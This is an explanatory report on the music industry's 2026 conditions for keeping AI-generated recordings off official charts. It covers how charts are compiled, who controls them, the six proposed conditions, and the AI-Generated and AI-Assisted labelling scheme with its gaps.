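# The music industry's 2026 plan to keep AI-generated tracks off the charts

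## How music charts are compiled and who controls them

A music chart ranks the recordings that people bought or played most, usually over a week. An official chart is one that a country's record industry recognises as its own. On 29 July 2026, eleven music companies proposed six conditions, all of which a recording made with generative AI must meet to appear in an official chart. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound from patterns in existing material. The eleven included Universal Music Group, Sony Music and Warner Music Group, the three largest record companies, known as the majors. On 30 July, IFPI, the recording industry's international trade body, began applying the conditions to the charts it runs, and the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) rewrote its chart code in August. The plan covers only rankings, so shops and streaming services can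 still offer recordings that fail the conditions. How much the plan can achieve therefore depends on where charts get their data and who writes their rules.

### How a chart is compiled

A chart compiler collects the data, sets the eligibility rules and publishes the result. In Australia, ARIA does all three and sets out the procedure in its Charts Code of Practice (ARIA, 2026).

To enter a recording in most ARIA charts, its supplier, usually a record company or distributor, must send ARIA a form naming the recording and the charts it should compete in. ARIA does not count sales from before the start date on the form. Independent artists can file the form online without being ARIA members. The supplier also lists the recording's identifiers, chiefly its barcode and its ISRC, a code unique to each track, which ARIA uses to add up sales and streams of the same song from different outlets.

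Shops, download stores and streaming services send in their figures for the week. Physical sales come from the tills of a sample of shops, while downloads and streams come from the services' own counts. Files that arrive after 10.30 on the Friday morning following the chart week are not counted. A stream counts only if it lasts long enough to earn the rightsholder a royalty and the listener asked for it. Starting a playlist counts as asking.

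Next, ARIA tests the files for errors and signs of manipulation. A burst of sales at one shop may have a legitimate cause, such as a signing session, and suppliers must give five days' notice of such events. If nobody can explain the burst, ARIA excludes the suspect figures or, if it can't, the whole file. When a fan buys four copies of an album in one transaction, ARIA counts only one where the data allow.

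The remaining figures are incomplete and come in different units. ARIA scales up physical album sales from its sample to estimate a national total, using the major record companies' wholesale shipments as a guide. Some streaming services cannot deliver all seven days of data in time, so ARIA scales up their counts proportionally to cover the full week. It then converts streams into sales equivalents, adds everything together, and publishes the ranking, which it describes as an approximation.

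### Turning streams into sales

Conversion involves the most judgement of these steps. A buyer pays for a song once, while each stream generates a tiny payment, so no exchange rate between the two is obviously right. ARIA bases its rate on income, comparing what an average stream earns with what a track sale earns. It keeps separate rates for paid subscriptions and free, ad-supported listening, and reviews them every quarter.

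Billboard, the American trade magazine behind the main US charts, changed how its album chart counts streams in January 2026. One album unit now equals one album sale, ten sales of songs from the album, 1,000 paid streams or 2,500 ad-supported streams, according to Music Business Worldwide's *On-demand streams to count more under Billboard’s new method*. A unit previously took 1,250 paid or 3,750 ad-supported streams. The ad-supported figure will fall again in 2027, to 1,500, according to Stereogum's *YouTube Streams Will Once Again Count Toward Billboard Charts* (2026).

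Suppose a hypothetical album sells 400 copies and 2,000 single-song downloads in one week, and its songs collect 6 million paid streams and 5 million ad-supported ones. The purchases count as 400 + 2,000/10 = 600 units under any of the three rules. Under the 2026 rule, the paid streams add 6,000,000/1,000 = 6,000 units and the ad-supported streams add 5,000,000/2,500 = 2,000 units, for a total of 8,600.

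| Billboard rule | Units from purchases | Units from paid streams | Units from ad-supported streams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2026 | 600 | 4,800 | 1,333 | 6,733 |
| From January 2026 | 600 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 8,600 |
| From January 2027 | 600 | 6,000 | 3,333 | 9,933 |

The album has the same audience in all three rows, but its total rises by almost half. Competing albums gain from the same changes, so its rank may not move. However, an album with many non-paying listeners rises relative to one whose fans subscribe.

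In the same example, ten song downloads make one unit, as do 1,000 paid streams, so one download counts as much as 100 paid streams or 250 free ones. Britain's singles chart adopted a similar rate in July 2018, when it began counting 100 subscription streams or 600 free ones as one sale, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Official UK Singles Chart adds video, downgrades ad-funded streams*. On the British album chart, 65% of the albums that reached number one in 2025 did so in a week when CDs, vinyl and other physical formats supplied most of their chart units, according to Hypebot's *Official Charts Opens Its Data Vault With New PRO Platform* (2026).

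A sales chart ignores streams and counts only purchases, mostly downloads. Streaming brings in 84% of US recorded music revenue, according to YouTube. A recording on a sales chart competes only with the other music people bought that week, which can be very little.

Houghton (2026), in *How Indie Artists Can Chart on Billboard With <1K In Sales*, advises independent musicians that 300 to 800 first-week album sales will often secure a place on Billboard's blues or folk chart, compared with 10,000 units or more for the Billboard 200, the main album chart. An album must cost at least $3.49 to qualify for Billboard's sales charts, so 300 copies at the minimum price come to $1,047. Some of the smaller genre album charts also count streams, but an act would need 300,000 paid streams, or 750,000 free ones, to collect the same 300 units.

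### Who owns the charts

ARIA is a trade association, and record companies control its chart rules. Changes to the code come from a committee of senior executives from ARIA's member companies, and the ARIA board makes the final decision. As a safeguard, when a member company disputes a ruling, its employees on the committee may only state its position, and a board member whose company has a stake in the recording must stand aside. But if ARIA rejects an independent artist's song, the people hearing the appeal still work for, or answer to, established record companies.

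In Britain, record labels share control of the charts with retailers and streaming services. Official Charts Company's *Who we are* lists the company's two owners as the BPI, the association of British record labels, and ERA, whose members include Spotify, Amazon, YouTube, the retail chain HMV and hundreds of small record shops. Each owns 50%, according to Music Business Worldwide's *official charts*. The public company register, in Companies House's *THE OFFICIAL UK CHARTS COMPANY LIMITED*, lists the same two as the parties with significant control. If votes follow shares, British labels cannot impose a chart rule that the retailers and streaming services oppose. The Official Charts Company also compiles the Irish and French charts under contract to those countries' record label associations.

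Billboard is a commercial publication. No trade body owns its charts, so neither IFPI nor a national association can rewrite its rules. But it depends on the companies that supply its figures. YouTube wanted a free play to count as much as a paid one. Billboard refused, and YouTube announced that it would withhold its data after 16 January 2026, as The Express Tribune's *YouTube to stop submitting US streaming data to Billboard charts in 2026* (2025) reported. Billboard replied that its method balanced consumer access, revenue analysis and guidance from the industry. By November it had agreed to the 1,500-stream rate, and YouTube said that it would return. YouTube got less than the equal treatment it had asked for, but the dispute shows that a large enough data supplier can get a chart rule changed without owning any part of the chart.

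The streaming services also publish their own rankings, which they alone control. YouTube pointed readers to its own charts when it left Billboard's. Spotify has run a Viral 50, and Berklee's *'It Is Wildfire'* describes how the song "Ashes" spent more than two months on the American and global versions of that list before it began to appear on Billboard's charts. A recording that an official chart excludes can still appear in these rankings unless the service excludes it too.

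Vinnie Freda, who heads the chart-history publisher Record Research, argues in Hypebot's *What's in a Number?* (2026) that the services keep too much of their data to themselves. He says this makes it expensive for journalists and historians to find out what people listened to.

### What a chart place is worth

A chart position is valuable mostly for publicity and standing, and it pays no royalty. BBC Radio 1 has built a weekly programme around the British singles chart for decades and added a Sunday preview in 2019, according to the Official Charts Company's *Our charts and data*. An unknown act can use "Billboard-charting" as a credential with promoters, journalists and playlist editors. Houghton concedes that charting has lost some cachet but maintains that fans and the industry still take notice of it.

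A recording that ARIA excludes from the Australian charts can also lose its sales certificates and awards. In Australia, a single or album goes gold at 35,000 sales-equivalent units and platinum at 70,000. These certificates are based on a running total, so a recording can earn one without ever having a big week, and ARIA issues them only for its members' releases. Under the code, if ARIA finds a recording ineligible, it can withdraw the certificates along with the chart position, and the recording cannot compete for an ARIA Award. ARIA can also take back a No. 1 Award, as DW reported.

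Chart success doesn't guarantee lasting income. *The Chart Is the Scoreboard. The Catalog Is the Score* (2026), a guest column in Hypebot, gives the example of the American rock band Weezer. According to the column, the album that had the band's biggest chart week is their least valuable, while one that peaked at number 16 still brings in steady income three decades later.

### Earlier disputes over eligibility

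Charts have always left some music out. In the 1990s, a song could be played heavily on American radio and MTV and still be missing from the Hot 100, Billboard's main singles chart, because its label had not officially released it as a single. Stereogum lists this among the chart's historical flaws. It made the Hot 100 of those years an unreliable record of what Americans were hearing.

In Britain, tracks from Ed Sheeran's new album filled most of the top 20 in March 2017, because streaming allowed every song on a popular album to chart as if it were a single. The Official Charts Company responded by limiting each lead artist to three songs in the singles chart. It also began requiring 300 streams instead of 150 to equal one sale once a song had spent ten weeks on the chart and had a sustained fall in sales. HITS Daily Double's *U.K. REVAMPS SINGLES CHART...AGAIN* described the aim as support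 for new talent. Popjustice's *Your definitive guide to the new Official Chart rules* (2017), which nicknamed the change "The Sheeran Clause", accepted the three-song limit but complained that the chart would still give a poor picture of what people consumed.

Both sides had a point. The rule made the chart a less literal count of listening, but the compiler did this deliberately to help new records break through. The 2026 conditions for AI raise the same question of whether a chart should count all listening or let its compiler decide which listening counts.

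Many other rules exist because people cheat. Freda, who spent 35 years at record labels, saw manipulation himself, and he recalls a 1989 murder involving executives of Cashbox, a rival chart magazine, that arose partly from a quarrel over rigged numbers. To prevent cheating, Official Charts Company's *Rules for Chart Eligibility* (2023), which covers British albums, requires customers to be genuine. A label may not buy or stream its own records to raise their chart position, or pay a shop for a position. An album boxed with a T-shirt counts only if its dealer price is at least 80% above that of the standard edition. Record companies may package and sell their music however they like, but a release that breaks the rules does not chart. ARIA's code takes the same approach, and since August 2026 it has also excluded recordings that are "not substantially human created".

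### Generative AI music services

That last rule is a response to services such as Suno and Udio, which generate recordings from written requests. The user types a description, such as "slow country ballad, deep male voice, about leaving a small town", and either supplies lyrics or lets the service write them. The service soon returns a mixed track with singing and instruments, and the user can ask for another version or change part of it. Nobody has to sing or play a note, but some users start from their own melody or vocal, which makes it harder to say who made the recording.

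The developers train the models on very large collections of existing recordings. Broadly, a model learns which sounds tend to follow one another and which words describe them, and it uses those patterns to construct new audio without needing to splice together old songs. Record companies are suing over whether the developers needed permission to use the recordings.

Putting the track on sale takes little more effort. For a modest fee, a digital distributor will deliver it to streaming services and download stores and provide an ISRC. The French streaming service Deezer alone receives tens of thousands of fully AI-made tracks a day. Once on sale, these tracks generate the same kind of sales and streaming data as any other recording, and the data don't show whether a person sang. To treat AI recordings differently, a chart compiler has to ask the supplier how the recording was made or analyse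 the audio.

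## The proposal of 29 July 2026 and its six conditions

The coalition behind the proposal included the three majors; two other large companies, BMG and Concord; HYBE, the South Korean company behind BTS; Believe, a French distributor that owns TuneCore, through which artists release their own music; and four independent labels, Dirty Hit, Glassnote Records, Mom+Pop Music and Partisan Records. According to the press release reprinted in RAMP's *Labels Propose Rules For AI-Related Recordings*, the coalition asked official chart compilers and industry bodies around the world to consider six conditions for recordings made with generative AI. It offered to help put them into practice but set no deadline.

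The release mentioned neither IFPI, the record companies' international body, nor the RIAA, their American association, as Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* pointed out. But IFPI (2026) published the same conditions almost word for word a day later, and said that it had consulted its member companies in developing them. Charts in IFPI's network therefore received a programme from IFPI with the same conditions that record companies had suggested the day before.

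### What each condition requires

A recording made with generative AI must meet all of these conditions:

1. Any generative AI service used on it is "properly authorised and lawful".
2. It is "substantially human made".
3. It raises no concerns about stream or chart manipulation.
4. It complies with applicable laws, including those on copyright, related rights and personality rights.
5. Its release does not breach the terms of the AI service.
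6. Streaming services and other outlets tell listeners about the AI use, in line with any applicable law or industry labelling standard.

The authorisation condition applies to every AI service used to make a track, regardless of how the track sounds, so a single unauthorised service disqualifies the recording. The coalition did not specify whose authorisation counts. Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026) takes authorisation to mean a full licence from the music industry, which only a small minority of AI services have.

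The central condition, "substantially human made", is also the vaguest, because the coalition neither defined the phrase nor set a percentage. Outside its list of conditions, the release adds that tracks meeting the industry's "AI-Generated" definition would not be eligible. Under the definitions published by ARIA, that label covers recordings in which AI produced the lead vocal, a key instrumental performance or everything. IFPI's announcement omits the sentence about eligibility, so a chart compiler using only that text would have no guidance beyond the phrase itself. The companion label, "AI-Assisted", is for recordings created substantially by humans, who sang the lead and played the primary instruments. An AI-Assisted track presumably meets the condition, since the wording is so similar, but neither text states this.

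The manipulation condition goes further than charts' existing efforts to filter out fake plays. ARIA usually discards an unexplained burst of streams. Under the coalition's text, the whole recording is excluded, and the compiler needs only a concern, not a finding of fraud. The condition applies no matter who caused the problem, so a rival could get an artist's song removed from the chart by buying bot streams for it. Kircelli (2026), in *IFPI sets new principles for AI-generated music to qualify for official charts*, notes that the industry has yet to define such concerns fully and may leave the details to chart compilers.

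The legal condition applies to the recording itself. Related rights belong to performers and record producers and protect a particular recording, not the song. Personality rights let people control the use of their name, likeness and, in some countries, voice. If a licensed service produced an unauthorised imitation of a living singer, the track could satisfy the authorisation condition and still break the law. Laws differ by country, so a track could be eligible in one and not in another.

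The condition on terms of service makes a track's eligibility depend partly on the AI company's contract with its users. If a service lets only paying subscribers release what they make, a song released from a free account would be ineligible even if it broke no law. According to Complete Music Update, the major labels want AI services to operate as "walled gardens", where users can share their tracks only inside the service. A track made on one of these services and released on Spotify would breach the terms and could not chart. A musician who wants to chart might therefore get little use from a service even if record companies had fully licensed it.

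Disclosure depends on AI labels, which suppliers apply voluntarily, though Complete Music Update observes that the scheme becomes less voluntary for anyone hoping to chart. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026), published on 10 July, promised the labels only for "the near future", and IFPI began applying the chart conditions 20 days later. Artists also can't make a streaming service display a label. If a distributor passes on an honest declaration and the service doesn't show it, listeners aren't told, and the proposal doesn't specify whether the artist should lose the chart place.

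### Who has to prove what

The conditions apply only to recordings "developed with generative AI services"; the ordinary chart rules cover records made without AI. "Developed" is vague, and might include a song whose writer sketched the melody with a service, then recorded it from scratch with a band, leaving no AI audio in the result. Steve Canfield argues in Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) that composition leaves no acoustic trace, so nobody can check how much of the writing a person did. The labelling scheme avoids this problem by leaving out lyrics and composition, but the chart conditions neither include nor exclude them. It is also unclear whether a model that a musician runs on a home computer counts as a "service".

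Once a recording falls under the conditions, the compiler must leave it out if there is "reason to believe" that it fails any of the six, even without proof.

In one respect, though, this wording favours the artist. Under the full text, a recording stays in the chart unless somebody has a reason to think it fails the criteria. Under the summary that opens the release, a recording qualifies only if it meets them, which sounds as if the artist must show compliance. Suppose a compiler knows that a song contains an AI backing part but not which service made it. The full text would allow the song in, while a strict reading of the summary would keep it out until somebody showed that the service was authorised.

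The coalition did not say what evidence counts as a reason, who should collect it or whether the artist may reply. Its text contains no verification procedure. Complete Music Update argues that the authorisation condition could not be enforced unless artists and labels named every AI tool they used and there was a clear guide to which tools are licensed, but the coalition asked for neither.

Australia's chart code sets out procedures that a compiler adopting only the coalition's text would have to devise for itself. ARIA acts when it "reasonably considers" that a recording breaks the rules. It can ask the supplier for information about eligibility and may exclude the recording if the supplier refuses to help. When it announced the change, ARIA (2026) explained that artists can also contest an exclusion and submit evidence that their recording qualifies.

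### Two common misreadings

The companies would still admit songs made primarily by humans to the charts, according to Engadget's article, although its headline, *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*, could suggest a ban on all AI music. A singer can use AI for part of an arrangement and reach number one, provided the recording meets the other conditions. A song that fails them can stay on sale.

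Some accounts also give the wrong number of conditions. Digital Trends' *The music industry wants AI slop kicked off the charts* said a track must meet "three key conditions", and Houghton (2026), in *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards*, also listed three. The mistake is understandable because the coalition and IFPI both opened with "three core criteria" (authorised service, human made, no manipulation) and gave the full list further down. A musician who relied on the short version might take a backing part from a licensed service, release the song unlabelled and lose the chart place.

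### Four invented tracks

Four hypothetical songs show how the conditions work together. None of them imitates a real singer or has suspicious streams, and every service involved lets its users release their music. "Authorised" here means licensed by rightsholders.

- The prompted song: a user typed a request into a licensed service, which generated the whole track. It carries the AI-Generated label.
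- The licensed strings: a singer and band recorded their own song and added a quiet string part from a licensed service. It carries the AI-Assisted label.
- The unlicensed strings: the same song, with the same label, but the string part came from an unlicensed service.
- The hidden drums: a singer and a guitarist recorded their own song, took the drums from a licensed service and told nobody.

| Condition | Prompted song | Licensed strings | Unlicensed strings | Hidden drums |
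|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised service | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| Substantially human made | Not met | Probably met | Probably met | Probably met |
| No manipulation concerns | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Complies with the law | Met | Met | Unsettled | Met |
| Within the service's terms | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| AI use disclosed | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| Result if the compiler knows everything | Excluded | Eligible | Excluded | Excluded |
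| Result if the compiler knows only the label | Excluded | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |

The prompted song is ineligible despite its licence, because AI sang the lead vocal and the proposal's separate sentence about AI-Generated tracks rules that out. The six conditions alone would leave room for its maker to argue that choosing among 40 versions and rewriting the lyrics was human work.

The licensed strings are eligible as long as they stay in the background. If they played the track's most memorable melody, a compiler could call them a key instrumental performance, which would make the track AI-Generated. It is similarly unclear whether the drums count as a key performance, since they matter far more in a dance track than in a ballad. Neither the conditions nor the label definitions give a way to tell a key part from a supporting one.

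Listeners might hear no difference between the two string parts, and they would see the same label, which shows how much AI was used but not which service. A chart compiler would have to find out where the strings came from to exclude the unlicensed version. Whether that version also breaks the law depends partly on copyright disputes that courts have not yet resolved.

The song with the hidden drums fails only the disclosure condition. If a journalist exposed the drums and the duo then added the label, the song would meet every condition from that point on. The text does not specify whether the song could return to the chart or whether its earlier positions would stand.

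As the table's last row shows, a chart compiler that relied on labels would admit two of the three tracks that break the conditions. It would catch only the track whose maker had declared that AI made everything. The plan therefore needs another source of information, such as audio analysis or tip-offs, or it will penalise makers for being honest about their use of AI.

### The companies' reasons

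The coalition's main complaint is that many AI tracks come from tools trained on artists' music without permission. It argued that charts should not celebrate recordings "unjustly built upon their work". It also linked these tracks to streaming fraud. Deezer's estimate that up to 85% of streams on fully AI-made music were fraudulent in 2025 supports that link, at least for one service. Lastly, the companies want charts to honour human artists. Victoria Oakley, IFPI's chief executive, similarly said that charts "celebrate human artistry and endeavour" as well as tracking sales.

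These reasons support different conditions, so someone who accepts only one of them has no reason to accept the whole plan. Unauthorised training is a reason to exclude the version with unlicensed strings, but not the prompted song, which was made with a licensed service. Only the wish to honour human artists justifies excluding the prompted song. That wish does not justify treating the two string parts differently, because the same people sang and played on both versions.

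Fraud is a weaker argument for new chart rules. Streaming services commonly pay rightsholders from a shared pool, so fake plays take money from the other rightsholders. AI tracks that exist only to collect plays do this, according to testimony to Canada's parliament published by openparliament.ca. But removing a track from a chart doesn't stop its fake plays from earning royalties. Chart compilers already had rules against manipulation, so the new condition mainly lowers the standard of proof for AI recordings.

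Honouring human artists can also conflict with the charts' purpose under ARIA's code, which is to report accurately what people consume. Annabelle Herd, ARIA's chief executive, says the charts will remain a "transparent measurement" of consumption. But she adds that a chart rewarding unlicensed AI output would undercut the recorded music ARIA represents. She is openly defending the record companies' interests, and critics object to those interests shaping the rules.

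### The proposers' own interest

When a compiler removes a song from a chart, every song below it moves up one place. The coalition's members release many of those songs, so they would gain from the conditions even if the conditions were entirely fair.

Record companies also have influence over the chart compilers who make the decisions. Complete Music Update notes that many compilers belong to record industry trade groups or have record companies as clients, and presumes they will be keen to comply. ARIA's safeguards against conflicts of interest only partly help, because its dispute procedure does not require a board member to stand aside when that member's company has the song one place below the disputed one.

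Some of the proposers also have a financial interest in AI licensing. Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, told staff in September that the company's artists and songwriters would share in revenue from Suno's more than 2 million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). A chart rule that steers musicians towards licensed services helps whoever earns from the licences. Digital Trends concluded from the labels' lawsuits and deals that they want to control the terms of AI music rather than block it. The labels don't all agree on those terms, since Universal and Sony were still suing Suno when they joined Warner in the proposal.

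Some features of the plan count against the charge of self-interest. It makes no exception for the coalition's own releases, so a Universal star's track with hidden AI drums would be as ineligible as an unknown duo's. It also bars fully generated tracks made on licensed services, even though a hit from one of them would promote a business that pays the labels. Bodies that do not compete for chart places, including the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the organisation behind the Grammys, endorsed the labelling scheme but not the chart conditions. Chris Castle, a music attorney quoted by Houghton, fairly praised the companies for reaching a consensus in an industry that often fails to, although companies with a shared interest can be expected to agree.

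Some musicians' representatives doubt that the labels' approach to AI protects artists at all. The American Federation of Musicians has sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they licensed its members' recordings to Suno and Udio without paying or crediting the players. In an open letter covered by The Line of Best Fit's *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements*, creators' organisations demanded that artists and songwriters be able to refuse the use of their music in AI systems. Jess Partridge of EMMA, a European alliance of music managers, accused the major companies of agreeing global licences without asking creators for consent. If these critics are right, a service could count as "properly authorised" under a record company's licence even though the musicians on the recordings never agreed.

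An IFPI spokesperson, quoted by AXS TV, replied that its members had sued infringers, pushed for legislation and developed new licences to make sure artists and songwriters were paid. This defends the companies' record on AI but does not address whether they should have so much say over which songs can chart. An appeal panel independent of the record companies would partly meet that objection, but the coalition did not propose one.

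## The "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted" labels

Nineteen days before the coalition proposed its chart conditions, eight music organisations announced a voluntary scheme for labelling recordings made with generative AI. Three of them represent independent labels, A2IM in the United States, IMPALA in Europe and WIN worldwide. The others were IFPI, the RIAA, the Grammys, SAG-AFTRA and the Human Artistry Campaign, an alliance of more than 180 creative and sporting organisations.

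Each label applies to a single track, not to an album or an artist. The suggested icons are an upper-case "AI" for AI-Generated and a lower-case "ai" for AI-Assisted. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here* compared them to the parental advisory sticker that has marked explicit lyrics for more than 35 years.

The heads of IFPI and the RIAA said that fans want to know whether and how a recording used AI. According to their announcement, 44% of the tracks uploaded to Deezer in April were AI-generated, and Apple Music classified more than a third of its new uploads as "100% AI". But this music accounts for under 0.5% of listening on Apple Music, according to *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026).

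### The two definitions

The full wording appears in IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI*. A track is AI-Generated if generative AI produced "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements of the recording". The text gives three examples:

- "Lead vocal performance generated by AI"
- "Key instrumental performance generated by AI"
- "Entirely prompt-generated AI music"

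The word "or" joins the examples, so a recording needs to match only one of them to qualify. Other kinds of recording could also qualify, since these are only examples.

A track is AI-Assisted if it "was created substantially by humans and expresses human creativity", its makers used generative AI "for some expressive elements", and humans "performed the lead vocal and primary instruments".

Recordings made without generative AI have no label. A missing label could therefore mean that the maker used no generative AI, that the maker used it but didn't disclose it, or that the streaming service doesn't show the labels.

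The AI-Assisted definition is the closest thing to an explanation of "substantially human made". Its sentence about who performed is useful for charts because it replaces the question of how much of a record is human with the narrower one of who sang the lead and played the main instruments. An artist could answer that with raw vocal takes or session files. But the backers called their definitions "high-level guidelines" and wrote them to inform listeners. If a streaming service misjudges a borderline song, it displays the wrong icon, whereas the artist loses a chart place if a chart compiler makes the same mistake.

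### Borderline recordings

A track with an AI vocal over a human band is clearly AI-Generated, even if the band wrote the song and played every note. This is stricter than the announcement's own summary, which describes the labels as separating "wholly AI recordings" from those where artists used AI in limited ways. A recording with a human band isn't wholly AI. A track with a human singer over an AI band is also AI-Generated, because AI gave the key instrumental performances.

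An AI drum part, like the one in the hidden-drums example, could fall under either label. Because one definition refers to "key" performances and the other to "primary" instruments, a single track can fit both. If a guitar band adds a memorable AI saxophone solo, humans still performed the primary instruments, but the solo is plausibly a key performance. In dance music, a producer may program every part and perform none of them. If that producer adds one AI backing vocal, the track seems to belong under AI-Assisted, but it is a stretch to say that a human "performed" the primary instruments.

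The definitions don't settle how to label a track when AI changes a human voice. In voice conversion, a person sings the song and a model re-creates the take in another voice, keeping the melody and timing. The track is eligible for a chart if "performance" means the phrasing, which came from a human, but excluded if it means the sound on the record, which AI generated. The definitions also don't distinguish between a singer who uses conversion to restore a voice lost to illness and someone who uses it to sound like a star. A SAG-AFTRA contract with record companies shows that the industry can be more precise, since it treats a digital replica of one artist's voice differently from a synthetic voice blended from several.

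AI mastering probably needs no label. Mastering adjusts the loudness and tone of a finished mix, and a tool that only does this adds no singing or playing. The same SAG-AFTRA contract acknowledges that record companies have long used what it calls "traditional AI" at every stage of production. It is less clear whether tools that repair damaged audio by generating the missing parts need a label, since some of the resulting sound is new.

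The American law firm Venable argues that such cases call for more precise terms. Its *We Need a Taxonomy* (2026) separates tools that assist a human process, such as noise removal, from tools that generate new music, imitate a particular performer or replace an existing product such as background music. It notes that generation alone ranges from a drum fill to a complete track, and calls for disclosures that describe what the AI did. The industry's scheme is more detailed than the plain "AI" or "not AI" label that Venable criticises, but a listener who sees the lower-case icon can't tell whether AI supplied the strings or the backing vocals.

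### How a declaration reaches the listener

Only the people who made a recording reliably know how they used AI, so the information has to come from them. They declare it to their label or distributor, which sends it to the streaming services in the same electronic message as the title, credits and release date.

DDEX, a standards organisation founded in 2006, designs the format of these messages, and labels and distributors worldwide use it. According to DDEX's *Electronic Release Notification Message Suite*, version 4.3.1 added a way to signal that generative AI made all or part of a recording, or of one person's contribution to it.

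LabelGrid's *XML reference*, a distributor's technical manual, shows how answers on the upload form become coded values. The form has separate questions about the recording and the composition, each with four possible answers. "No generative AI was used" becomes *None*, "Minor AI assistance only" and "AI generated material portions" both become *Partly*, and "Entirely generated with AI" becomes *All*. The track as a whole takes the higher of its two values. Each contributor also gets a value, and a fully artificial singer is credited as "GenerativeAI", without a name.

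These codes don't line up with the industry's labels, as four hypothetical tracks show.

| Recording | Industry label | LabelGrid code for the track |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted track, everything by AI | AI-Generated | All |
| AI lead vocal over a human band | AI-Generated | Partly |
| Human band with quiet AI strings | AI-Assisted | Partly |
| Human band playing a song written entirely by AI | None | All |

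A streaming service that received only the track code could not choose the right icon, because it could not tell the AI singer from the quiet strings. It might mark the human band's recording as AI-Generated. The individual credits would help because they show an AI vocalist, but the service would still have to decide whether an AI instrument was "key". DDEX could solve this by adding a field for the label. It describes its current signal as "very simple" and is still discussing how to pass such information to consumers. Venable (2026) raised the same problem in September, arguing that terms such as "AI-assisted" must keep their meaning as data moves between systems.

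### What Spotify and Apple Music ask for

Spotify committed to the DDEX standard in September 2025, with 19 distributors and other suppliers as partners. It argued then that AI use is "a spectrum, not a binary", and that the industry should not have to classify every song as either AI or not AI. Spotify began testing AI credits on 16 April 2026, with DistroKid as the first distributor, according to We Rave You's *Spotify is now showing AI credits in song info* (2026).

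The credits name the role that AI played, such as lyrics, vocals or production, which tells a listener more than either industry icon would. If a track has both human and AI vocals, the artist should credit them separately. However, the credits are optional, only some distributors support them, and listeners have to look for them in the mobile app. Spotify notes that they do not appear as track-level labels, the format that the industry scheme calls for.

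Apple Music introduced its own AI tags on 4 March 2026. Suppliers can tag a track, composition, artwork or music video when AI made a "material portion" of it, and Apple lets them decide what qualifies. Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags* reported that the system had no visible way to check what suppliers declared, and that Apple's specification treated a missing tag as a statement that no AI was used.

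Anthony (2026), in *Apple's New AI Transparency Tags Could Make the Situation Worse*, objected that Apple had described the tags as both required and optional. Leaving one out would break the rules if the tags were required, but if they were optional, it should not count as a declaration that humans made everything. Apple clarified on 20 August that suppliers would have to use the tags, and promised listeners a visible "Made With AI" label later in the year. Suppliers could still break the rule by leaving the tags off music made with AI, which would then look the same as music made entirely by humans.

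The three systems can describe the same song differently. If a band performs lyrics that AI wrote, Spotify can credit AI for the lyrics, Apple requires its composition tag, and the industry scheme gives the track no label.

### Whether anyone uses the labels

Three days after the announcement, no major streaming service had said it would adopt the labels, according to Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026). The Digital Media Association, which represents large streaming services, asked record labels and distributors for accurate data and promised to keep working with them and with DDEX, but did not commit to using the icons. Suno supported transparency in principle and pointed to its work on watermarking. It thought artists, rightsholders, distributors and streaming services should decide together how disclosures look, rather than leave that to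 AI developers.

Since then, the services have set different policies. Stereogum's *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026) reported that by August, Deezer and Tidal were labelling fully AI-generated music, Bandcamp and Qobuz had banned it, and the dance music store Beatport had announced a ban along with tags for AI-assisted tracks. Amazon Music had not announced a policy.

On 24 November Tidal went further and said it would remove every fully AI-generated track starting on 9 December. It expected to delete about 29 million songs and then reject 80,000 to 85,000 a day, according to MacRumors' *Tidal Bans AI Music, While Apple Music Sticks to Labels* (2026). The upper-case icon would still have some use on Tidal, because a track by a human band with an AI singer counts as AI-Generated under the industry's definition but is not fully AI-generated.

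No major service appears to have started using the two industry icons by late November 2026. Artists who want to chart can still disclose their AI use through Spotify or Apple, but chart compilers can't yet rely on a song having an industry label.

### The songwriting gap

The scheme leaves out lyrics and composition "at this point", along with music videos and cover art. If someone got lyrics from a chatbot and a melody from Suno, then threw away the generated audio and recorded the song with a band, the track would need no label. But if a songwriter wrote the words and music and played every instrument, but used an AI voice because they couldn't sing, the track would be AI-Generated and the coalition would keep it off the charts. The scheme gives performing more weight than writing, although many people would say the songwriter had done more of the creative work.

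Steve Canfield, a former professional composer, wrote about the gap for Hypebot. He accepts that the industry had an honest reason for it, since nobody can check who or what wrote a melody, but points out that Apple had included composition in its tags four months before the industry chose a narrower standard. Marcus Schmahl also noted the omission in an article for the music technology site Gearnews.

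The difficulty of checking how a song was written is a weaker reason than it seems for leaving composition out of the labels. The scheme already relies on artists to be honest about small AI parts in human recordings, and LabelGrid's form asks about composition in the same way as it asks about the recording. A stronger defence is that charts rank recordings. Singers have long had hits with songs that other people wrote, and chart compilers haven't asked how the writers worked. But this defence is hard to reconcile with the coalition's aim of honouring human artists if those artists include songwriters.

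According to Canfield, the songwriters' royalty societies ASCAP and BMI in the United States and SOCAN in Canada tell members not to register works that AI wrote entirely, but accept works that it wrote in part. A song written entirely by AI could still reach a chart without an AI label if a human band recorded it, even though its maker couldn't register it with these societies.

The backers presented the scheme as unfinished. IFPI said the labelling would evolve with technology and that it expected to give fans more information as adoption grew. Helen Smith, who heads IMPALA, called the scheme "an important initial step" towards a system for tracing where music comes from (IMPALA, *Music Community Introduces New Labelling Programme to Distinguish Generative AI*, 2026). Neither gave a date for adding songwriting.

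### How voluntary the labels are

The label is voluntary, but under the coalition's disclosure condition, an artist who used AI for a string part must declare it to chart. The objection is that the industry introduced the label as optional and, within three weeks, proposed penalties for artists who don't use it.

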